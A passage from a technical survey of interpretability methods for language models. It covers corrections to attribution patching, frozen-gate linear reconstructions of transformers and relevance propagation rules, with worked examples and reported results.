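$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \nabla M(a_k) \cdot s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^{\top} H(a_k)\, s \right], \qquad a_k = a + ks .$$

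With $L$ again bounding how fast the Hessian changes, each step has an error of at most $L|s|^3/6$. There are $K$ steps, so the total error is at most

$$\frac{L\,|\delta|^3}{6K^2} ,$$

and doubling the number of steps divides the bound by four. For the neuron that rises from −4 to 3, a single step gives −0.049, which is even further from the truth than the gradient alone, because GELU curves downward at −4. Five steps give 3.015.

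The midpoint version of integrated gradients has the bound $L|\delta|^3/(24S^2)$. Each Hessian step takes two backward passes, so $S = 2K$ for equal compute. The bound for integrated gradients is then 16 times smaller than the Hessian bound, so the Hessian bound doesn't show that second derivatives are better than more gradients.

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives some of their results.

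| Model and task | Attribution patching | One Hessian step | Five Hessian steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two people | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, two people | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two people | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
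| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

In the "later year" task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. In the "facts" task, it completes factual statements.

A single step more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the two-person task. Zhang and Wang explain that the displacement there is too long for a second-order approximation, and shorter steps did repair most of the damage. Elsewhere a single step reduced the error, though often only slightly. Zhang and Wang say it reduces the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but those figures match a separate measurement, the median over all heads. For the five most important heads, the reduction was 34% for GPT-2 small on the two-person task and 4% for Pythia-410M on facts.

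With ten backward passes each, five Hessian steps and ten-point integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the Hessian steps were slightly better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also say their method takes 3.5 times less compute on the hardest task because it beat integrated gradients with 35 points, which had an error of 18.47%. But integrated gradients had an error of 17.26% with only ten points, so the extra 25 points did not reduce the error.

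That result and the errors of 40% to 64% on facts are odd, since more points should bring the average closer to the exact effect. Unless the score has very narrow jumps along these paths, much of the remaining error probably doesn't come from curvature. It could come from rounding or from a difference between the patch that the gradients describe and the patch that the experiment measured.

### What a second-order correction costs

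Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one Hessian step. If each head needs its own Hessian-vector product, the correction takes more computation than patching the head exactly. They also describe a cheaper version that computes a single product for all components together and takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. Its result for component $i$ is

$$\delta_i^{\top} \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j ,$$

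which includes the curvature between $i$ and every other component. The effect of patching $i$ alone depends only on the term with $j = i$.

The difference can be large. If the score is $ab$ and both inputs are 2.5, setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 6.25, and the gradient predicts exactly that. The shared product halves this correct estimate by adding a correction of 3.125, because it is computed as if $b$ were falling too. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that in Qwen3-8B on the two-person task, with all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of a head's interactions with the others was typically 77 times its own curvature.

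### The reliability score

To find the estimates that need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the attribution patching estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta|} .$$

A score near 0 means curvature barely changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. The GPT-2 head that attribution patching underestimated more than fourfold scores 1.32, and the neuron that rises from −4 to 3 scores about 13. Both scores correctly indicate that the gradient estimate is unreliable, but the single-step correction moves the neuron's estimate in the wrong direction.

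In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the heads and neurons whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The overall AUROC was 0.70. It rose above 0.97 when Zhang and Wang excluded either the quarter of components with the smallest displacements or the quarter with the smallest true effects, so most of the mistakes involve components with little effect.

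Using the score to decide which components to correct doesn't save any Hessian-vector products, because the score's numerator is the correction itself. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute, but this seems to leave out the compute needed for the scores. The score is better used to choose which components to patch exactly or to correct in several steps.

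### Using a few exact patches to correct the rest

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method, Guided-AP, needs no second derivatives. It patches a few components exactly, compares the results with the attribution patching estimates, and uses the errors to correct the estimates for everything else. For the MLP neurons of one layer on one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
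2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group exactly.
3. Add the median error of these 64 neurons to the estimate of every neuron not yet measured.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates exactly, and use the measured values for all 256.

The method works when most errors have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign. The median is safer than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20, so correcting by the mean would make most of the estimates worse. The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the final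 error on the two-person task, compared with making no correction.

On Gemma-2-9B neurons, Guided-AP had 17% lower error on the two-person task, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on facts than a strong alternative with the same running time. The alternative runs exact patches for the largest estimates and leaves the others uncorrected. The errors were already small, as the two-person results on a subset of the prompts show. Here the error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

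| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 74 |
| Five Hessian steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five Hessian steps took longer than patching the whole layer exactly, partly because of the implementation. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, but the program ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

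Part of Guided-AP's improvement may come from correcting rounding errors. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the reference scores with more precise arithmetic, the reductions fell to between 10% and 23%. Every exact measurement subtracts the same unpatched score, so a rounding error in that score would shift all the measurements equally, and the method learns to predict such a common shift.

A second version of Guided-AP uses errors measured on earlier prompts to correct estimates on new ones. If attribution patching has a consistent error for a head across a task's prompts, the average of the measured errors can correct that head's average effect on new prompts. The team made 1,600 exact measurements over 50 prompts for each task and model, then tested the corrected averages on 100 other prompts. On facts, the correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B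 and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. Only 13% to 18% of the heads had any measurements, and the rest kept their original estimates.

The correction didn't help on every task. It made Qwen2.5-7B's averages 52% worse on the two-person task and had no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The team measured heads on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, so the measured errors may not represent errors on other prompts. The initial measurements also take time. The team projects that the correction becomes worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, and that exact patches are a better use of time for shorter analyses.

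### Changing the backward pass to estimate joint effects

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that the effect of patching one component alone is often the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose an attention head divides its weight equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other, so the output stays the same. Each token looks unimportant, although removing both would change the output.

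The gradient has the same blind spot. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the token's score before the softmax is

$$s_j \sum_{k} s_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

When all the tokens with substantial weight have similar $g$, the differences vanish, and so does the gradient. The researchers call this attention self-repair and found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

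Their method, GIM, leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention more evenly. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and only the first two tokens matter, the gradient for each of these is 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient roughly triples.
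- It holds the scale factor of each normalization fixed, so that lowering one component's contribution doesn't raise all the others.
- It halves the gradient wherever two factors that depend on the same input are multiplied, as in attention scores and gated MLPs. For $(4x)(5x)$ at $x = 3$, gradient times input is 360, twice the true value of 180. Halving corrects this. The rule comes from relevance propagation, as do the rules of a related method, RelP.

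Much of GIM's benefit comes from the fixed normalization and the halving, which other researchers had already proposed. GIM scored 0.59 on a test of how well it finds the input words that matter to Gemma-2-2B's answers to yes–no questions. The score fell to 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed normalization and 0.09 without the halving.

On a benchmark that tests circuits in four language models, GIM scored higher on average (2.13) than EAP (0.93) or the best version of EAP-IG (1.56). In Zhang and Wang's tests of single heads, however, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For GPT-2 small on the two-person task, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching.

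The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The circuit benchmark replaces all the edges outside the circuit at once. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a method that measures isolated effects correctly scores both at zero. It then leaves both out, and the circuit fails. GIM gives both a positive score and keeps them. In a test of single heads, that positive score counts as an error, because removing one head changes nothing. The halving can also cause errors when measuring the effect of a single change. When $x$ falls from 3 to 2.9, $(4x)(5x)$ falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts 12, and GIM predicts 6.

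Exact patching has no approximation error, but that does not guarantee a high-scoring circuit. On a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, its circuits scored 0.85 on the benchmark, compared with 2.47 for GIM. Scores above 1 need careful interpretation because they mean that the circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen when it leaves out edges that work against the right answer. Edin and colleagues found that GIM and EAP-IG performed about equally on a second measure, which rewards circuits for matching the full model rather than outperforming it.

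| Method | What it corrects | Cost beyond attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| AtP\*, softmax recomputation | Saturated attention when patching queries and keys | Less than two forward passes |
| AtP\*, GradDrop | Effects that cancel between paths | One backward pass per layer |
| Integrated gradients, separate paths | All curvature along each patch, given enough points | $S$ forward and backward passes per component |
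| EAP-IG | Flat gradients at the clean prompt, with all components changing together | About five forward and backward passes for all edges |
| One Hessian step | The second-order term | At least one backward pass per component, or one for all if interactions are mixed in |
| $K$ Hessian steps | Curvature along each patch, with an error bound proportional to $1/K^2$ | About $2K$ backward passes per component |
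| Guided-AP, one prompt | An error that most components share | 256 exact patches per layer in the tests |
| Guided-AP, many prompts | A head's average error, if it recurs across prompts | 1,600 exact patches per task and model in the tests |
| GIM | Redundant attention, rescaling by normalization and double counting in products | Almost none |

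## Exact linear reconstructions from frozen gates

Attribution patching estimates how an output would change. Dividing the current output among the inputs instead requires a map without a constant term, and the tangent map usually has one. A frozen-gate map is a matrix with no constant term. It depends on the current input, and in a model without biases, multiplying it by that input gives exactly the model's output.

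### Holding one factor of each product fixed

GELU and SiLU are both products of the pre-activation and a second factor that acts as a gate:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If we hold the gate at its current value, each neuron just multiplies its pre-activation by a constant. A plain GELU layer without biases then becomes the matrix

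$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\Phi(z))\,W_{\text{in}}, \qquad F(x)\,x = f(x).$$

The Jacobian instead has the slopes $\Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$ in the middle. The extra term $z\,\varphi(z)$ comes from the change in the gate, which $F$ leaves out.

The other nonlinear parts of a transformer also split into a factor to freeze and a factor that is linear in the input.

| Part | Held at its current value | Left free | Resulting linear map |
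|---|---|---|---|
| GELU neuron | $\Phi(z)$ | $z$ | multiply by $\Phi(z)$ |
| SiLU neuron | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ | $z$ | multiply by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ |
| SwiGLU layer | the gate $\mathrm{SiLU}(Gx)$ | $Ux$ | $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathrm{SiLU}(Gx))\,U$ |
| RMSNorm | the denominator $r$ | $x$ | $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)/r$ |
| Attention head | the attention pattern $A$ | the vectors $x_j$ | $A_{ij}W_OW_V$ from token $j$ to token $i$ |

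Automatic differentiation can compute the whole map if we stop the gradient in the right places. In PyTorch, `detach` returns a value that is treated as a constant during differentiation. We write GELU as $z$ times the detached value of $\Phi(z)$, detach a SwiGLU gate before multiplying it by $Ux$, detach the attention weights after the softmax, and detach the denominator of RMSNorm. The forward pass gives the same numbers as before, but the Jacobian of the altered program is the frozen-gate map, which is therefore also called the detached Jacobian. If we miss one of these places, the Jacobian includes that factor's derivative and the reconstruction is no longer exact.

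Each part reproduces its own output exactly, so every later part receives the right input. For a text of several tokens with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the result is one matrix per token:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i\,x_i .$$

Each $F_i$ depends on the whole text because every token affects the gates and attention patterns. Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators in the same way, and some rules for propagating relevance also freeze the activation functions.

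Biases break the exact match. With them, the GELU layer becomes

$$f(x) = F(x)\,x + W_{\text{out}}\big[\Phi(z) \odot b_{\text{in}}\big] + b_{\text{out}} .$$

For a single neuron $\mathrm{GELU}(x + 1)$ at $x = 1$, the output is 1.954, and the frozen map assigns half of it to the input and half to the bias. Adding an extra input that always equals 1 makes the equation linear again, but the bias's half of the output still can't be attributed to any token. Biases on attention queries and keys don't cause this problem because they affect only the frozen attention weights. Many recent open models have no biases in their linear layers, so the method works on them directly, but GPT-2 does have biases.

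### Comparing the two maps when the input moves

In the three-neuron example, the gates at $x = (1, -1)$ are $\Phi(1) = 0.8413$, $\Phi(-1) = 0.1587$ and $\Phi(2) = 0.9772$. Multiplying each neuron's rank-one matrix by its gate and adding them up gives

$$F \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.819 & -0.977 \\ -0.977 & 1.136 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.796 \\ -2.113 \end{pmatrix}.$$

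This is the layer's output with no constant term. To see how well $F$ predicts changes, we lower the first input by various amounts and compare $F\delta$ and $J\delta$ with the true change. Each error below is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change.

| Displacement | Frozen-gate error | Tangent error |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0) | 14.6% | 0.9% |
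| (−1, 0) | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| (−2, 0) | 19.3% | 39.5% |
| (−4, 0) | 139% | 181% |

The frozen-gate map is much worse for the short move, about equally good for the move of 1, and better for the move of 2, but both maps are useless by −4.

The graph of a single neuron explains the pattern. The tangent map replaces the GELU curve with the line that touches it at $z$, so it has the right value and slope there. The frozen-gate map uses the straight line from the origin to the curve's current point. That line has the right value at $z$ and again at zero, but usually the wrong slope. After a move of $\Delta$, its error is

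$$(z + \Delta)\,\big[\Phi(z + \Delta) - \Phi(z)\big] \approx z\,\varphi(z)\,\Delta .$$

The approximation holds for small $\Delta$. Halving a small step halves the frozen-gate map's error and quarters the tangent map's error. In this direction, the frozen-gate map's error therefore stays at about 15% of the true change, however small the step.

The move of −2 takes neuron 3's pre-activation to 0, where the frozen line is exact. It takes neuron 1's to −1, where the true output is −0.159, the frozen line gives −0.841, and the tangent line gives −1.325. The frozen-gate map is more accurate here because the move happens to take both pre-activations to zero or past it.

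The tangent map can be more accurate for other long moves. If a GELU neuron's input rises from 0.5 to 4, its output rises by 3.65. The tangent map predicts a rise of 3.04, and the frozen-gate map predicts 2.42.

With gated neurons, the frozen-gate map can get the sign of the change in the hidden value wrong. For the SwiGLU neuron with $g = 2$ and $u = -3$, raising both by 0.5 lowers the hidden value by 0.491. The tangent map overstates this fall, but the frozen-gate map predicts a rise of 0.881, because it includes the increase in $u$ but not the increase in the gate that multiplies it. The frozen-gate map is more accurate when $g$ and $u$ are both set to zero. The hidden value then rises by 5.285, exactly as the frozen-gate map predicts, while the tangent map predicts a rise of 11.830.

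With RMSNorm in front of the layer, doubling the input does not change the output. The true Jacobian correctly predicts this, but the frozen-gate map predicts that the output will double.

### Frozen-gate maps of language models

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) computed detached Jacobians for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each Jacobian maps the token embeddings to the output embedding, the final vector from which the model computes its logits. In Llama 3.2 3B, the Jacobian has one 3,072 by 3,072 matrix per token, and computing all the matrices for an eight-token text takes about ten seconds on one GPU. For longer texts, Golden computed only the leading singular vectors, which takes much less memory. This made it possible to compute the top singular vector of each token's matrix for texts of more than 400 tokens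 on an 80 GB GPU.

The relative error of the reconstruction was about $10^{-14}$ in double-precision arithmetic. In an earlier version, which also included a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Golden reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision. The error grows as the arithmetic becomes less precise, which is consistent with rounding error.

A close match is therefore a check that the gradient stops are in the right places. It is not evidence that the model computes its output by a linear mechanism, because the match holds algebraically for a bias-free transformer with any weights, even random ones.

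Golden's baseline, the ordinary Jacobian times the embeddings, is weak. This product measures how fast the output changes when all the embeddings grow in proportion, so it need not match the output. The tangent map with its constant term matches the output exactly.

### Low rank and decoded singular vectors

Golden's more interesting claim is that the matrices have very low rank. Golden measures this by the stable rank,

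$$R = \frac{\sum_i S_i^2}{S_{\max}^2},$$

where the $S_i$ are the singular values. It is 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero singular value and $n$ for one with $n$ equal values. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation.

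Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. A value of 1.06 is consistent with six more directions at a tenth of the largest singular value, or 600 at a hundredth. The matrix $F$ in the three-neuron example has singular values of 2.51 and 0.44, but its stable rank is only 1.03. The contribution of a direction also depends on how much of the embedding lies along it. Keeping only the top few singular vectors and measuring how much the output changes would be a more direct test.

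Golden interpreted the directions by matching them to tokens. A right singular vector is a direction in the input, so its nearest token embeddings show what it responds to. The model's output weights turn a left singular vector into candidate next tokens. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading right singular vectors matched words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some unrelated tokens. The left ones matched plausible continuations, such as "most" and "first".

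Likely next words are partly guaranteed to appear among the top left singular vectors. A nearly rank-one matrix maps almost every input close to the direction of its top left singular vector, so the token that contributes most to the output will have a top left singular vector that resembles the output embedding. That embedding, by definition, decodes to the likely next words. The lesser singular vectors are more informative. For "The broken", one of these vectors in Qwen 3 4B matched the Chinese words for "bicycle", "vase", "necklace" and "window", all things that can break. Golden found related non-English tokens for 38 of the 100 phrases in Qwen, and hardly any in Llama.

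Golden also computed maps from the embeddings to each intermediate layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers' singular vectors decoded to nothing intelligible. From about layer 25, they matched words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". The predicted word, "only", became prominent in the last layers. Some of the decoded word lists are hard to explain, such as several for the token "out" that contain "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait".

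In the lists for the first token, "The", "bridge" is the best match for the top left singular vector of the token's matrix from layer 28 to layer 32. The embedding of "The" is the same in every text that starts with that word and contains nothing about bridges, so this match can only come from the gates and attention patterns, which also depend on the later tokens. The map therefore assigns to "The" a contribution that exists because another token in the prompt is "bridge". The sum over tokens is still exact, but each token's share leaves out that token's effect on the gates.

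### The map as a steering operator

Golden also used the maps to change what models write. The first step is to compute the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", which the model completes with "Bridge". During a new prompt, the layer's activation is mixed with the result of applying this old map to the new embeddings:

$$\lambda\,f_L(x_{\text{new}}) + (1 - \lambda)\,F_L(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}} .$$

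Here $f_L$ is the layer's normal output and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B's text about a trip to Arizona included a trail in the Grand Canyon called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge", and Gemma 3 12B's output included a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

Golden calls these pilot results and presents one example per model. The examples show that the map's output can carry a concept into another text, which Golden takes as validation that the map captures real semantic representations. A simpler explanation is available if the intermediate map is also close to rank one. Such a map turns almost any embedding into a multiple of the same vector, so applying it resembles adding an ordinary steering vector whose strength varies by prompt. A comparison with that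 vector would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything. The steering also applies the map to an input other than the one where it is exact, so the accuracy of the reconstruction does not support this use.

### Many matrices give the same output

If $K$ is any matrix that sends $x$ to zero, then

$$(F + K)\,x = Fx = f(x),$$

so $F + K$ reproduces the output just as exactly as $F$. For one embedding of 3,072 entries, the matrix has about 9.4 million entries, and matching the output imposes only 3,072 equations on them.

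Control engineers have known about this freedom for decades. They write nonlinear dynamics as $f(x) = A(x)\,x$ and treat $A$ as constant at each moment. Çimen notes in *State-Dependent Riccati Equation (SDRE) Control* that such a matrix exists for every continuously differentiable function with $f(0) = 0$. With one variable, $A(x)$ must equal $f(x)/x$ away from zero, but with more variables there are infinitely many choices, because $\alpha A_1 + (1 - \alpha)A_2$ is exact whenever $A_1$ and $A_2$ are.

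Dolgov, Kalise and Saluzzi (2022), in *Optimizing semilinear representations for State-dependent Riccati Equation-based feedback control*, give a recipe for making new matrices from an old one. In any row, pick two columns $j$ and $k$, add $h\,x_k$ to the entry in column $j$, and subtract $h\,x_j$ from the entry in column $k$. When the matrix multiplies $x$, the two changes cancel for any number $h$. Applied to the first row of our example, the recipe can produce either of these:

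$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.796 & 0 \\ -0.977 & 1.136 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2.796 \\ -0.977 & 1.136 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices give exactly (2.796, −2.113) at $x = (1, -1)$, but the left one attributes the whole first output to the first input, while the right one attributes it to the second input.

The choice of matrix matters when someone uses it for more than reproducing $f(x)$. Dolgov and colleagues simulated a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, starting far from upright. With one matrix, the controller failed after 1.2 time units, but with another that described the same dynamics just as exactly, it brought the pendulum to rest.

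The rank also depends on which exact linear map is chosen. For any function $f$ and any nonzero $x$, the matrix $f(x)\,x^{\top}/|x|^2$ has rank one and maps $x$ to $f(x)$. Golden's low ranks are therefore specific to the frozen-gate map, and other exact maps of the same computation could have much higher ranks.

The frozen-gate map is far from arbitrary. It uses the model's weights and the gate values from the actual run, and it follows the same rule for every input. In a plain GELU layer, if we require each neuron to multiply its own pre-activation by a number, that number has to be $\mathrm{GELU}(z)/z = \Phi(z)$.

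That argument doesn't cover gated neurons. The hidden value $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ is also $g$ times $\mathrm{sigmoid}(g)\,u$, so we could freeze the second factor and leave $g$ free:

$$W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(Gx) \odot Ux\big)\,G .$$

This map is also exact, but it uses each neuron's gate direction $G_i$ instead of $U_i$. For the neuron with $g = 2$ and $u = -3$, it attributes the hidden value of −5.285 to whatever produced $g$, while the map that freezes the whole gate attributes it to whatever produced $u$. Golden's choice to freeze the whole gate is a convention, and the two maps cannot be distinguished by any reconstruction test.

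RMSNorm has a similar ambiguity. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, its true Jacobian sends $x$ to zero, so we can add any multiple of that Jacobian to the frozen map $I/r$ and still get the exact output.

### What the map is still good for

Golden states that the map is accurate only at the input where it was computed, and expects it to be extremely different a short distance away. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), which Golden co-wrote, calls such models "point-wise" linear for this reason. Bias-free ReLU networks, by contrast, are piecewise linear, meaning one matrix is valid throughout a region of inputs.

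Golden adds that accuracy at nearby points matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens. But researchers often want to understand changes such as replacing "Marin" with another place name, which is a long move through the embedding space. The discreteness of tokens makes the lack of local accuracy a bigger problem for such questions.

The map is still useful as an exact account of one output under a stated convention. It divides the output embedding among the input tokens without any training, and the same construction divides any layer's output among its inputs. To interpret a token's contribution as the effect of removing it, a researcher still has to test this by removing the token. To learn about a model in general, a researcher would need to compare the maps for many texts. Arcadia Science describes this as exchanging an extremely difficult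 mathematical problem for a challenging data problem.

The limits are less severe in the bias-free ReLU networks that Arcadia Science trained on biological data. Each frozen gate there equals the ReLU's slope, 0 or 1, so the frozen-gate map is also the Jacobian. This matrix splits a cell's position on a two-dimensional plot into contributions from each gene that add up exactly to the position. It also predicts how a small change in each gene's activity would move the cell on the plot.

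## Relevance propagation and its conservation rules

A frozen-gate map divides a model's output among its inputs with no constant left over. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method developed to explain image classifiers, uses nearly the same construction but starts from a different requirement, called conservation: the shares must add up to the output score at every layer. LRP takes one score, such as a logit or the difference between two logits, and works backwards, splitting each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that feed it. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for convolutional image networks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

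### Splitting relevance in a linear layer

Suppose a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and we already know the relevance $R_j$ of each output. The basic rule splits $R_j$ in proportion to the terms of the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

An output with two inputs of 1, weights of 3 and −2, and no bias has a value of 1. If its relevance is also 1, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −2. A bias would also receive a share. Arras and colleagues point out that the relevance of the input tokens therefore adds up to the logit only in a model without biases, and they suggest setting all biases to zero to check an implementation.

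The division by $z_j$ causes trouble when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. The ε rule adds a small number to the size of the denominator, replacing $z_j$ with $z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)$. (This ε has nothing to do with the constant in normalization layers.) In the example, $\epsilon = 0.25$ gives 2.4 and −1.6, so a fifth of the relevance disappears. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. For inputs that are zero or positive, it is

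$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma\,w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma\,w_{kj}^{+})}\,R_j ,$$

where $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1. As γ grows, the first input's share approaches 1 and the second's approaches 0. Arras and colleagues say that rules of this type suit the convolutional layers of image models, while the ε rule works well on text.

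The basic rule doesn't need the division at all. If we write each relevance as an activation times a coefficient, $R_j = z_j\rho_j$ and $R_i = x_i\rho_i$, the rule becomes

$$\rho_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\rho_j ,$$

which is how backpropagation passes a gradient through a linear layer. Differences between LRP and gradient times input can therefore arise only in the nonlinear parts. Arras and colleagues prove that gradient stops in those parts are enough to implement the usual rules for transformers. On their hardware, this ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that calculates relevance explicitly at each layer.

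### Where gradient times input loses the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used this connection to test gradient times input one component at a time. If a component has inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, and each output has the relevance $R(y_j) = y_j\rho_j$, the chain rule gives the inputs

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \rho_j\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

The component conserves relevance if the $R(x_i)$ have the same total as the $R(y_j)$.

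Normalization fails badly. For LayerNorm without its learned scales and offsets, Ali and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i) .$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the total relevance remains. The paper calls this relevance collapse. As in the earlier RMSNorm example, the total measures the effect of scaling up the whole input, which normalization removes. To prevent the collapse, the paper treats the denominator as a constant, which makes the layer linear.

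In the three-neuron GELU example with RMSNorm in front, the first output is 2.796, and the two inputs get these shares of it:

| Treatment | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.542 | −0.542 | 0 |
| Normalization factor fixed | 2.169 | 1.085 | 3.254 |
| Normalization factor and GELU gates fixed | 1.819 | 0.977 | 2.796 |

In the collapse, nonzero shares cancel each other, and the second input appears to work against an output it supports. In a transformer, the residual stream carries relevance around the normalization in front of each layer, but not around the final normalization before the logits. The relevance of the last residual stream vector therefore adds up to almost nothing.

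The second row of the table still has the wrong total because of the GELU neurons. Gradient times input assigns a neuron's pre-activation $z$ a relevance of $z\,\sigma'(z)$ times the neuron's coefficient, but the neuron's output contributed $\sigma(z)$ times that coefficient. At $z = -1$, $z\,\sigma'(z)$ is 0.083 and $\sigma(z)$ is −0.159, so the relevance has the wrong sign. The identity rule passes a neuron's relevance unchanged from its output to its pre-activation. This multiplies the coefficient by $\sigma(z)/z$, the neuron's frozen gate. Arras and colleagues note that early LRP implementations for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, left this rule out.

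Attention adds relevance or removes it. Ali and colleagues write the output of a head at one position as $y = \sum_i p_i x_i$, where the weights $p_i$ are the softmax of the scores $q_i$, and leave the linear map $W_V$ for a separate step. Gradient times input then assigns the inputs a total of

$$\Big(y + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q, x)\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y},$$

where $f$ is the output score and the covariance weights the tokens by $p_i$. Ali and colleagues prove this for centred scores and inputs, but it also follows without that assumption. Growing every input by 1% raises each $x_i$ by 1% and each score by about 2%, because a score is the product of a query and a key. The first change produces the term $y$ and the second produces the covariance.

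For example, suppose a query of 1 attends to two tokens with values 1 and 2, which also serve as their keys. The attention weights are 0.269 and 0.731, and the output is 1.731. Gradient times input assigns a total relevance of 2.124, which is 23% more than the output. Holding the attention weights fixed gives the tokens 0.269 and 1.462, which sum to the output, but the query then receives no relevance even though it helped determine the attention weights.

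Ali and colleagues tested the combination of fixed attention weights and fixed normalization on text, image and molecule classifiers. They report that it beat earlier explanation methods on most tasks when they added or removed the inputs it ranked as relevant.

### The half rule for products

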